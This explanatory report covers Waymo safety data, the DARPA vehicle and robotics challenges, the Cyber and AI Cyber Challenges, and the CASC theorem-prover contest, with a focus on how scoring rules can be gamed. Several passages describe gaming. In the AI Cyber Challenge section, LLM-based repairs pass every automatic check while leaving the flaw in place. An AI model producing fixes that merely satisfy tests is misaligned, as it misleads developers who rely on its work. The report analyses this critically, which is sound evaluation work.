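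Waymo's robotaxi service was open in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). State data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show that it gave 1,528,823 rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, and that its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger. *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* (Buntz, 2025) reports 1.4 million rides in the first quarter of 2025 for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu.

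Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, nearly three times the total a year earlier. Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the districts where its cars drive most. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about 3 instead of the 58 expected at the human rate.

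These are the company's own figures, but IIHS found much the same for injuries, with 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was 68% for all crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. It was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes belonged in the count. They could not calculate rates for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

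The evidence is strong for injuries on city streets and weaker elsewhere. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to Waymo's reliance on roads mapped in advance. Deaths are still too rare to compare with much precision. At the 2005 American rate of 14.5 deaths per billion miles, human drivers would have caused about four deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

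Self-driving cars still have trouble with rare situations. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a student on foot in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The student reported minor injuries. That month in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote agent in Michigan. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, the NTSB reports. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. In November the federal road safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 vehicles over their behavior around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

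Later that month California barred Waymo from its freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state did so because three cars had driven into construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles to correct how they responded to closed lanes and police hand signals. The company said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault.

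### Did the race predict or cause this?

The race results could support almost any forecast. DARPA took the six finishers as proof that autonomous urban driving "could become a reality", and it did. McBride and colleagues considered the same finishers and rejected predictions that carmakers would sell driverless cars by 2015, and they were also right. A race measures how good vehicles are on one day, but predicting when they will be good enough also requires knowing how fast they are improving. The two estimates of about one failure per 100 miles gave little indication of that rate.

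The course included some situations that driverless cars still handle badly. Vehicles had to deal with construction in Area B and roadblocks in Area C, and Waymo's cars were still driving into closed lanes in 2026. But the course had no school buses or police signals. The rules also excluded remote assistance, which driverless taxis now depend on in difficult cases, so Boss had to get out of trouble on its own.

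The argument that the races helped create the driverless-car industry rests mostly on people and equipment. Thrun went on to Google, and Buntz writes that Carnegie Mellon alumni seeded two other companies, Cruise and Zoox. Buntz also credits the races with inspiring David Hall of Velodyne to build a rotating sensor with 64 lasers, which scans in every direction at once. Boss, Talos and XAV-250 all carried one in 2007. It became the industry standard at about $75,000, though similar sensors now cost a few hundred dollars.

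However, thirteen years passed between Victorville and the Phoenix service, and much of the technology changed in that time. According to Buntz, neural networks trained on real driving have replaced hand-written rules for recognising what is on the road, and maps are accurate to centimetres. The work also cost far more than any prize. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo secured $5 billion in loans in September 2026 alone. Carmakers had their own reasons to develop the technology, and the leading roboticists were working on autonomous vehicles before DARPA offered a prize.

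The technology transferred most directly to places that resemble the course. By 2009 Urmson's team was already working with Caterpillar to automate mining trucks, which drive on closed sites among trained staff. McBride and colleagues had also identified mining as a likely early use, and Caterpillar's driverless trucks have since moved about 9.3 billion tonnes. The races probably also brought forward the start of driverless taxi service in cities by putting the people and the sensor in one place, but nobody can say by how many years.

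## Later DARPA challenges: disaster robots and software repair

After the vehicle races, DARPA used the same format in two other fields. The Robotics Challenge (2012–2015) was for robots that could work in a disaster area. The Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) were for systems that find and repair flaws in software without human help.

### Eight tasks and a slow radio link

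DARPA created the Robotics Challenge in response to the 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where radiation kept people from doing urgent work. The challenge had three stages. Under DARPA's *VRC Rules*, teams in the first stage controlled a simulated robot and the best could receive a real one, so a team could get in with good software and no hardware. The second stage was a set of trials in December 2013, with tethers to catch robots that fell. Robohub reports that the organisers expected the winner to score about 15 points, but four teams scored more than that, including SCHAFT with 27.

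DARPA removed the tethers for the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015. According to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015), 23 teams competed for $3.5 million. Each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Each task was worth one point. Each team had two runs and kept the better result, with ties decided by time.

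The teams knew most of this course in detail. In the rules for the wall, which The Robot Report printed, DARPA gave the thickness of the plasterboard and promised that the drills would be charged, fitted with bits and set to the highest speed. DARPA kept only the surprise task secret. It involved a large switch on the first day and a plug on the second.

In the vehicle races, a team could not help its vehicle after the start, but in the Robotics Challenge people operated the robots throughout, from a place where they could not see the course. DARPA deliberately slowed the radio link to imitate a damaged network. Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues (2018), in *NimbRo Rescue*, report that operators could never send the robot more than 9,600 bits per second. The link from the robot to the operators carried 300 million bits per second outdoors, but inside the mock building it also dropped to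 9,600, except for one-second bursts at full speed. One burst could carry as much data as the slow link carried in nearly nine hours. The bursts became more frequent during the run, and after 45 minutes the link stayed at full speed.

Schwarz and colleagues belonged to the University of Bonn's team. Their software used the bursts to send detailed pictures and a three-dimensional map. Between bursts, it sent the positions of the robot's joints, some outline points and one small, heavily compressed picture per second. One operator wore a virtual-reality headset and moved the robot's arms with hand-held controllers. Others drove the base, chose camera views or started prepared movements. For the car task, an operator used a video-game steering wheel and pedal.

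### The robotics results

Three teams completed all eight tasks, so their times determined their ranking. The points and times below come from Scientific American's *Korean Robot Takes Home $2M Prize in DARPA Challenge*.

| Place | Team | Points | Time (min:s) | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KAIST | 8 | 44:28 | Humanoid with wheels at knees and ankles |
| 2 | IHMC Robotics | 8 | 50:26 | Atlas, a two-legged humanoid |
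| 3 | Tartan Rescue (Carnegie Mellon) | 8 | 55:15 | CHIMP, with tracks on its arms and legs |
| 4 | NimbRo Rescue (Bonn) | 7 | 34:00 | Four legs ending in wheels |
| 5 | RoboSimian | 7 | 47:59 | Four limbs and wheels |
| 6 | MIT | 7 | 50:25 | Atlas |
| 7 | WPI-CMU | 7 | 56:06 | Atlas |

Some points took more work than others. By Schwarz and colleagues' estimates from video, KAIST's robot turned the valve in 42 seconds but took more than ten minutes to cut the wall. It spent another 14 minutes moving between tasks. The Bonn robot was much faster overall but did not climb the stairs, because the team had run out of time to prepare for them. It later climbed stairs in the laboratory in 149 seconds. If it had done so in Pomona, it would probably have won by several minutes.

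The course also favoured robots that could roll as well as step, as four of the top five could. Rolling was a great advantage on flat floors with light debris. Robots could choose between crossing a field of debris and one of tilted concrete blocks, and the wheeled ones chose the debris. Their success is weak evidence that wheels would help in a collapsed building.

### Why the robots fell

The public mostly saw the robots fall. One compilation of the falls had 1.4 million views within a month, and Popular Science ran an article by Sofge, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*. The competitors wanted a better explanation, so for *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams to report voluntarily on what had gone wrong and compared the answers with video of the event.

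They hoped, among other things, to settle an argument between Carnegie Mellon's two teams. CHIMP was designed to make falling a minor worry, but it fell. The two-legged robot of WPI-CMU, a joint team with Worcester Polytechnic Institute that included Atkeson and colleagues, stayed upright. One explanation was that CHIMP's operators had hurried. The study found no robot that fell because it moved too fast, but hurrying did affect the operators. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task, a long delay or a reset, in which people physically help the robot.

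Small differences between practice and the event caused other failures. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The robot from AIST-NEDO, a Japanese team, misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had software bugs that they had missed despite long testing on replicas of the course. This resembles overfitting, since the teams had tuned their robots to the replicas and some of that tuning did not carry over even to the real course.

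Self-reports can leave out causes that a team did not notice, but they are fairly convincing about operator errors because a team has little reason to invent mistakes by its own people.

The scoring did little to reward reliability. In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report that their team, WPI-CMU, was the only one to attempt every task without a fall or a reset. It scored seven points on each day but came seventh because only the better run counted. IHMC's robot fell twice on the first day, was repaired, and took second place the next day. In a real disaster there might be nobody to repair it. Atkeson and colleagues thought that none of the robots, including their own, could cope with a site like Fukushima.

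### How much the robots did themselves

The points measured what the robot and its operators could do together. Atkeson and colleagues found that the leading teams divided the work similarly. A person marked the valve or door handle in a picture or map, and the software often refined the marked position and then carried out a plan written for that one task. The legged robots balanced themselves and planned their own steps, which an operator could correct. None of these robots could have obeyed an instruction such as "turn valve 204 counterclockwise", which would have required finding the valve and working out how to turn it.

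When the link failed, the robots could do little. WPI-CMU's robot lost contact in front of the stairs and waited for at least six minutes. CHIMP reportedly lost contact while driving and crashed the car, although programming the robot to stop would have been easy.

No team could prepare a robot for the surprise task, and the human operators supplied the general capability it required. Bonn's operator, who had never practised with the switch, used hand controllers to close the robot's hand around the lever, then lowered the whole robot to pull the lever down.

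DARPA slowed the link between operator and robot to encourage autonomy but never cut it completely, so teams could compress their data instead of automating the work. Atkeson and colleagues admit that many teams relied too much on the operator. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, watched 20 of the 23 teams in their control rooms and found better performance where the operator's abilities and the robot's were well balanced. This finding helps in designing human–robot teams, but it does not show how far any robot would have got alone. To measure that, DARPA would have had to repeat some tasks with the link off.

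Humanoids still have trouble with movement in 2026. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) sorts 1,073 humanoid failures and attributes 82% of them to control and 5% to cognition. Balance or gait was the visible problem in 32% of the failures. The study did not use DARPA's course, so it cannot show how many of the eight tasks a current humanoid would complete.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The systems in the Cyber Grand Challenge ran without human operators. DARPA modelled the contest on "capture the flag" tournaments, in which human security experts look for flaws in software and repair their own copies. More than 100 teams started, and seven systems competed in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 for nearly $4 million in prizes.

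The organisers had programs written specially for the event, to run on a simple operating system called DECREE. This made a good hidden test, because nobody outside had seen the programs. It also made the problem easier than it would have been with ordinary software, and a system built for DECREE could not simply be moved to a hospital's computers.

The score had to prevent an obvious trick. A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so a system that was scored on security alone could win by switching everything off. fuzyll, in *the only winning move*, a blog post, gives the formula for each program in each round:

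score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability measured how well the repaired program still worked, security measured whether it withstood rivals' attacks, and evaluation measured whether the system had found flaws in the original program. The three terms were multiplied together, so switching a program off reduced the score to zero. The official broadcast had shown two contradictory versions of the formula before fuzyll found it in a brochure.

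The scoring formula could also reward inaction, because a repair can slow a program down or break it, while an unrepaired program keeps working as supplied. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites one finalist's simulation in which an entry that took no action placed third. If that is right, five of the seven finalists would have done better by doing nothing. The calculation is a competitor's own, but the actual result also suggests that inaction could score well. Computerworld reports that Mayhem won despite being out of action for most of the closing rounds.

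Mayhem's makers, ForAllSecure of Pittsburgh, won $2 million. Xandra came second and Mech.Phish third. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to enter the human tournament at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. The tournament's organisers adopted DARPA's format so that Mayhem could take part. Mayhem came last, although at times it was ahead of some human teams.

### Real projects with planted flaws

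Seven years later DARPA returned to the problem in the AI Cyber Challenge, run with ARPA-H, the US agency for health research. The contest used real open-source software, which runs in banks, utilities and hospitals and whose code anyone can read. Entrants could also use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind AI chatbots. No usable LLMs existed in 2016. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. Several of the team behind the paper built the winning system and others worked for the organisers, so they knew the contest well but were not neutral.

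The final used 24 projects written in C or Java, such as Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. The organisers hid 63 flaws in them, most of them written by hand and modelled on past flaws. They could not reuse the past flaws themselves, because an LLM's training data might have included both the flaws and their repairs.

The tasks imitated the work of a software project. Systems had to search the whole project for 33 of the flaws, as a developer might before a release. The other 30 were in a recent change that the organisers pointed out. Systems also judged 13 warnings like those that automatic code checkers produce, and five of the warnings were false.

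| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on a warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The points reflect how much of a developer's time each item would save or waste. The first three lost value steadily until the deadline, when an answer earned half as much as an immediate one. The organisers then reduced a system's total on each task according to its accuracy. A system with 90% of its submissions correct lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost 6% and one with 40% lost 13%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share correct. This formula barely penalises occasional mistakes but discourages submitting guesses in bulk.

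Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of LLM credit for the final, which lasted about 143 hours. Teams could not touch their systems during that time, but they had three unscored rounds beforehand on similar material to find problems.

### Shares found and repaired

The figures below combine all the teams, so a flaw counts if any system found it. The semifinal figures come from DARPA (2024), and those for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

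| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Repaired, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws in the final as 70 and later corrected it to 63, so some news reports have lower percentages. The 68% is 43 of the 63 planted flaws, although DARPA's announcement describes it as a share of the flaws found.

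Most of the gain came from finding more flaws. Some of it may be due to changes in the contest. In the semifinal, a system could get credit only for repairing flaws it had proved, which held back systems that were better at repairing than at finding. For the final, the organisers dropped this rule and gave the teams larger budgets and more control over their computers. LLMs had also improved during the year. If the organisers had rerun an unchanged semifinal entry in the final, they could have separated these causes.

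DARPA also announced an average cost of about $152 per task, which it compared with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission, including a verdict on a warning. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,360 successful submissions. Many must have been duplicates, since there were only 63 planted flaws. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that were repaired gives about $8,300 per flaw. That is too high for a single system, because seven teams were doing the same work, but it is closer to what a buyer would want to know. Neither figure includes the two years of development.

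### What separated the teams

| Team | Score | Prize | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $4 million | No results on one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $3 million | Few points after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | $1.5 million | Few points after the fourth phase; 16.3 lost for inaccuracy |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 153.7 | – | 13.5 lost for inaccuracy |
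| Shellphish | 135.9 | – | Wrong settings for the LLM budget |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | – | A bug in submitting repairs |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | – | Central computer ran out of memory |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to stability. Preparing Wireshark for testing took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped two of the leading systems. A fault in routine housekeeping could hide a system's other abilities, as with Princeton's car in the 2005 desert race. Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech and Samsung, also wrote that "extreme engineering reliability" had been essential.

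Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, because it lost fewer points to accuracy penalties, as Trail of Bits (2025) suspected before the data came out. The later figures show that without the penalties, Theori would have had about 227 points and Trail of Bits about 220.

To find out how hard the flaws were to find and repair, Zhang and colleagues tried standard methods on them in the laboratory. Conventional automated testing found 34 of the 63. Two simple LLM-based tools, given proof of each flaw, correctly repaired 31 and 33. They conclude that a system that did only this, but reliably, would have finished in the top three. But six of the finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the conventional testing had missed, and the LLMs seem to be the main reason. The ranking was therefore a poor measure of the systems' new abilities.

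The repair counts also include repairs that passed every automatic check but that experts judged wrong when they read them. These made up 38% to 46% of the simple tools' passing repairs. One stopped an image program from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Others put an arbitrary limit on a loop without correcting the reason it never ended. For the more accurate finalists, the share judged wrong was 16% to 21%, which is still a lot for software that people mean to install without reading every change.

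### Planted flaws and real ones

Nobody knows how many flaws a real software project has, so organisers can't calculate what share of them a system found. Planting 63 flaws gives them a known total and ensures that every team faces the same flaws. The organisers can also choose a range of types and keep the flaws secret.

The method's weakness is that the share applies only to flaws like the planted ones. Some of these were artificial. A few carried a "flag" label of the kind used in tournaments and needed only to be deleted. In Wireshark and two other projects, the organisers deliberately made most of the flaws easy to find because they wanted to test repair. Changes that contained a planted flaw were at most 1,407 lines long, while the eight with none ran from 3,200 lines to over a million. A system that did well on the short changes had much less to search than it often would in practice.

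Every team's system also found at least one real flaw that the organisers had not planted. DARPA reported 18 such flaws and 11 repairs at the time of the final, and CyberScoop notes that all the repairs were in Java projects. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects and 12 repairs. Unlike results on planted flaws, these are direct evidence that the systems work on real software.

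The systems found 86% of the planted flaws. The share of real flaws they found was probably well below that, but nobody can say how far below. If they had found 86% of the real flaws too, the 25 they found would imply a total of about 29 (25 / 0.86), leaving only four in 24 large projects, which is hard to believe. The organisers took the projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software continuously, so the real flaws still there were mostly ones that earlier testing had missed. The planted flaws had not been through that testing.

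The systems also repaired 80% of the planted flaws they found, but 48% of the real ones. The second figure is rough because it is based on 25 cases, and several teams may have worked on each planted flaw while only one worked on each real one. Still, the gap is wide enough that the repair rate for planted flaws is a poor predictor of the rate for real ones.

### The released systems

DARPA required all seven finalists to publish their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the results. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* says this money was for teams that could show they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure.

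Getting developers to adopt the systems has been harder than releasing them. Zhang and colleagues explain that the systems ran on large groups of rented computers, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per project, while many open-source developers work alone on one machine. The systems also depend on the contest's own way of delivering tasks and collecting answers. OSS-CRS, a follow-up project at Georgia Tech, is trying to give them a common interface so that developers can run several together.

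General-purpose models have become much better at the same work. Zhang and colleagues point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in early 2026 showed striking results in finding and repairing flaws. They see such models and the finalists' work as complementary. Stronger models could make the next systems simpler and more autonomous. But a model working alone still hallucinates and can give different results between runs, so they think the finalists' ways of combining LLMs with conventional tools remain a useful guide.

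## CASC, the annual contest for theorem provers

In the AI Cyber Challenge, experts found that some repairs were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check. Theorem proving is less prone to this problem because a computer can check each small step of a formal proof. An automatic theorem prover is a program that receives assumptions, called axioms, and a statement to prove, called the conjecture, all written in a formal logic. It searches, without human help, for a proof that the conjecture follows from the axioms.

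Cailler and Guilloud (2025), in *The ProoVer Competition*, give a small example, a version of what logicians call the drinker paradox. Put into words, the axiom is that Ann, who is in a pub, is drinking. The conjecture is that Ann is drinking and that the pub contains someone of whom it is true that, if that person is drinking, everyone is. This sounds false, but it follows. Most provers would assume the opposite and look for a contradiction:

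1. Suppose the conjecture is false.
2. Ann is drinking, so the second half of the conjecture must be the false part. An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. So each person in the pub is drinking, and yet not everyone is.
3. Since not everyone is drinking, somebody is not. Call that person Bob.
4. By step 2 Bob is drinking, and by step 3 Bob is not. This is a contradiction, so the conjecture is true.

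Inventing a name for a person who must exist, as in step 3, is called Skolemization.

Each step is easy, but choosing which step to take is hard. A real problem can have thousands of axioms. Any two of them may combine to give a new statement, which can then combine with others. Provers differ mostly in how they decide which statements to combine next and which to throw away.

The CADE ATP System Competition (CASC) has compared theorem provers since 1996. CADE is the Conference on Automated Deduction, and ATP stands for automated theorem proving. Sutcliffe and Suttner (1997) reported on the first contest in *The Results of the CADE-13 ATP System Competition*. According to the official page, TPTP's *The CADE ATP System Competition*, the contest's purpose is to publicly evaluate the systems' relative capabilities, and it should also stimulate research and encourage people to build robust provers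 that others can use.

### The 2026 event

The 31st CASC took place in Lisbon on 27 July 2026. Geoff Sutcliffe of the University of Miami organised it, and a panel of three non-competing researchers oversaw it. *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026) lists 23 systems, which ran on 30 identical computers over about six hours of one conference day. The contest had four divisions, separated by type of logic.

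| Division | What the system receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| First-order theorems | Statements about all or some objects | A proof |
| Higher-order theorems | Statements that can also be about all or some properties and functions | A proof |
| First-order non-theorems | Usually a conjecture that does not follow from the axioms | A model, meaning a situation in which the axioms hold and the conjecture fails |
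| Unit equality | Equations only, such as the laws of algebra | A proof |

Each division has its own ranking and trophy. A team may enter as few divisions as it likes, but Sutcliffe says "wimping out is not an option", because the rules treat an absent system as having done worse than those that competed.

### Choosing the problems

The problems come from TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), a library covering subjects as different as ring theory, software verification and management. Anyone can download the library, so to keep some of the test hidden, Sutcliffe takes the problems from a new version that he releases only after the competition has started.

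Every problem in TPTP has a difficulty rating from 0.00 (easy) to 1.00 (unsolved), roughly the share of strong existing provers that fail on it. Only problems rated from 0.21 to 0.99 are normally eligible, because problems that nearly every entrant or no entrant would solve don't help to distinguish between entrants.

The rating rule also protects CASC from saturation. When provers improve, the ratings of the problems they can now solve go down, and problems that fall below 0.21 drop out. A previously unsolved problem becomes eligible once some prover has solved it. This selection makes a score hard to interpret on its own. A prover that solves 91% of the problems in a division has solved 91% of a set that excludes almost all easy problems and all problems that no program has yet solved.

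A random draw then picks from the eligible problems, subject to two constraints. The first limits near-duplicates, using the lists of very similar problems that come with TPTP. If a category needs N problems, at most N/(L + 1) may come from any one list, where L is the number of lists long enough to reach that limit. With 100 problems and four such lists, the limit is 20 from each. The second constraint favours problems that are new in the latest version of the library, until they make up half of the category or run out.

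Before giving a problem to the provers, the organisers remove its comments, shuffle its statements, and randomly reverse the way equations and implications are written, so that "a = b" may become "b = a". This stops the way a problem was originally written from helping or hindering a prover. It also makes familiar problems harder to recognise, but recognition is still possible because these changes leave the names of symbols alone. The rules therefore forbid teams from storing information about individual problems or their solutions.

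### What teams may tune

A prover must run with the same command line on every problem in a division, so its developers cannot adjust it by hand for individual problems. They may tune it to the TPTP problem library as a whole. The developers of E, a long-established prover, tested about 1,615 search strategies on various versions of TPTP and built 420 of them into the prover. E classifies each problem by simple features, such as the number of statements, and runs the strategies that did best on similar problems. Other teams use machine learning, which the rules allow if the result is not specialised to particular problems.

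This could produce overfitting to TPTP. The 2025 results, published by TPTP, allow a rough check. Only 43 of that year's 500 first-order theorems were new, though the selection rule allows up to half. Every system that solved anything solved a smaller share of the new problems than of the older ones. The winner, Vampire 5.0, solved 33 of the 43 new problems (77%) and 422 of the 457 older ones (92%). E solved 37% of the new problems and 76% of the older ones.

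But the new problems may have been harder. Prover9, which CASC enters every year in the same 2009 version, solved 19% of the new problems and 24% of the old, and nobody had tuned it to either set for years. With only 43 new problems, it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to overfitting. The higher-order and unit equality divisions had no new problems in 2025, so entrants could have practised on every problem they were given.

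### Soundness and acceptable proofs

Without checks, a program that answered "theorem" to every problem would get a perfect score in three of the four divisions. So before the competition the organisers test the provers on some statements that do not follow from the given axioms. In the non-theorem division, they test the systems on theorems instead. A system that claims to have proved a non-theorem must be repaired by a deadline or withdrawn. After the competition, the organisers run the systems on the whole of TPTP and can disqualify any they find unsound.

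CASC ranks systems by the number of problems for which they produce an acceptable proof or model, and breaks ties by average time. An acceptable proof must start from statements in the problem, contain no circular reasoning, leave out irrelevant steps and end at the conjecture or a contradiction. In 2025, iProver solved 367 first-order problems and E solved 364, but E placed second, ahead of iProver, because all of E's proofs counted and only 278 of iProver's did.

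The time limit probably doesn't matter much, because provers solve most problems quickly or not at all. A log of one run, published by TPTP (2026), shows a limit of 180 seconds. In 2025 Vampire took less than seven seconds on average for the first-order problems it solved.

### The state-of-the-art contribution

A prover can solve many problems without solving any that the others cannot, so CASC also publishes a figure called the state-of-the-art contribution. For each problem a system solves, its contribution is the fraction of systems that fail to solve that problem. The system's overall figure is the average over the problems it solves, leaving out those that every system solves.

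If ten systems compete, a problem solved by two of them is worth 0.8 to each solver, and a problem solved by nine is worth 0.1. A system that solves both averages 0.45.

A system that solved only the harder problem would average 0.8, so a prover can lower its average by solving more problems. The average also depends on which systems enter. If an eleventh system joined and solved nothing, the two problems would be worth 9/11 and 2/11, and the average would rise from 0.45 to 0.5 although no prover had changed. The average is therefore misleading unless it is reported with the number of problems solved.

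The organisers also list the problems that only one system solved. In 2025 there were 17 of these among the higher-order theorems. E solved seven of them and Zipperposition, another prover, solved five. Vampire 5.0, which won the division, solved none. Adding it to the other provers would therefore not have increased the number of problems solved on that test, partly because they already included an older version of Vampire.

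### The winners of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 event had 19 systems and eight divisions, according to Sutcliffe's *The CADE-30 Automated Theorem Proving System Competition* (2026). Vampire won all eight. CIIRC CTU's *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship* (2025) reports that no prover had done so before. The figures below are the numbers of problems solved, whether or not the proof was acceptable. The last column shows the winners of 2024, which the organisers re-entered unranked.

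| Division, 2025 | Problems | Vampire 5.0 | Second place | Winner of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order theorems | 500 | 455 | E, 364 | Vampire 4.9, 466 |
| Higher-order theorems | 500 | 449 | E, 395 | Vampire 4.9, 455 |
| First-order theorems with arithmetic | 150 | 131 | iProver, 74 | Vampire 4.9, 123 |
| Typed first-order non-theorems | 150 | 110 | iProver, 86 | iProver 3.9, 84 |
| Effectively propositional | 200 | 186 | iProver, 168 | – |
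| Unit equality | 300 | 263 | Twee, 258 | Vampire 4.9, 258 |
| Sledgehammer | 1,000 | 434 | E, 429 | Vampire 4.9, 441 |
| I Challenge yoU | 101 | 69 | E, 42 | Vampire 4.9, 70 |

Each object in a "typed" problem belongs to a kind, such as the integers. Effectively propositional problems reduce to a finite number of yes-or-no facts. In I Challenge yoU, entrants set problems for one another.

TU Wien Informatics' *VAMPIRE Proves Itself* (2025) announced that Vampire had solved more problems than all the other systems combined. That does not fit the score table, in which E and iProver together proved 731 first-order theorems to Vampire's 455. Vampire's lead was large among first-order theorems, but in unit equality it was five problems out of 300, and a different random draw of problems could easily have put Twee, which specialises in equations, first.

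In 2026 Vampire again won every division; this time there were four. TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) describes the margin as wide. Before the event, Olivier Roland, an independent researcher who had entered a prover called mrs, ran it at home on 800 first-order and unit equality problems and compared it with recent versions of Vampire and E. Vampire 5.0.1, the version that competed in Lisbon, solved 686 of the problems, E solved 489 and mrs solved about 183.

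Vampire has led for many years. By 2016 it had won the main first-order division at each of the last 14 competitions, according to *Things you Can’t do With a Vampire* (Sutcliffe, 2016). Its weakest division has been unit equality. Waldmeister, a specialist prover, won every time that division was ranked between 1997 and 2014, and Twee led it in 2023.

Vampire's long run of victories depends partly on its opposition. Its 2026 entry lists 19 people, while its rivals included provers by an amateur programmer and several independent researchers, and a model finder that began as an undergraduate project. But Vampire also faced serious competition from E and iProver, which experts have developed for many years. The team continues to change Vampire, and seems to have trained a model to help guide its search. The 2026 log shows Vampire loading a file called "loop7.pt", and programmers usually use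 the .pt format to store neural networks.

### Comparing one year with another

In 2002 Vampire 5.0 came first in the main division, solving 158 of 175 problems (90%), according to TPTP. In 2025 a different Vampire 5.0 (the numbering had restarted in between) came first with 455 of 500 (91%). The two percentages don't measure progress over those 23 years, because the problems were different and the rating rule had been removing those that became easy.

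The difficulty of the test changes from year to year, as the scores of unchanged programs show. Prover9 solved 131 of 500 first-order theorems in 2024 and 119 of 500 in 2025. Zipperposition entered the higher-order division under the same version number three years running and solved 440, then 433, then 415 problems. But LEO-II, an old prover that nobody now develops, went from 58 higher-order problems in 2023 to 88 in 2024, while Zipperposition's score fell. No single correction for difficulty would work for both programs, because the 2024 problems were harder for Zipperposition and easier for LEO-II.

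Re-entering last year's winners avoids the difficulty, because the old and new versions run on the same problems on the same day. DARPA had no such comparison for its desert vehicles. In 2024 the new Vampire 4.9 solved 471 first-order theorems and the re-entered Vampire 4.8 solved 370, according to TPTP. In 2025 the re-entered Vampire 4.9 beat its successor by 466 to 455, and it was ahead in four of the six divisions in which both versions ran. The previous year's Vampire also beat the new one in 2003, by 57 problems to 56, according to TPTP. Vampire has clearly improved over the long run but not every year, which a list of winners alone would not show.

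Even this comparison may be a little unfair to the older version, because teams can submit a system before the competition to have its results included in the ratings. If a new Vampire is the first program to solve a problem, the problem's rating drops below 1.00 and it becomes eligible, although the old Vampire will probably fail on it. This could explain some of the gap of 101 problems in 2024.

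Winners return for only one year, so they allow comparisons only between consecutive competitions. Prover9 allows comparisons over a longer period, and Sutcliffe describes it as "a fixed point against which progress can be judged". Today's leaders solve nearly four times as many of today's problems as Prover9 does. Prover9 is less useful for measuring how fast the leaders are improving, because its score will keep shrinking at any rate of improvement as the kind of problem it can solve gets easier for everyone and leaves the pool.

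### Breadth within classical logic

CASC is closer to a test of general capability than the vehicle races were. Each prover attempts hundreds of problems from many subjects, and nobody can adjust it between them. Vampire has won divisions in several kinds of logic, some of which require quite different methods, such as finding a counterexample instead of a proof. But the problems are all in classical logic, and people have already written them in a language the prover accepts. CASC doesn't test whether a program could choose what is worth proving or decide which axioms describe a situation.

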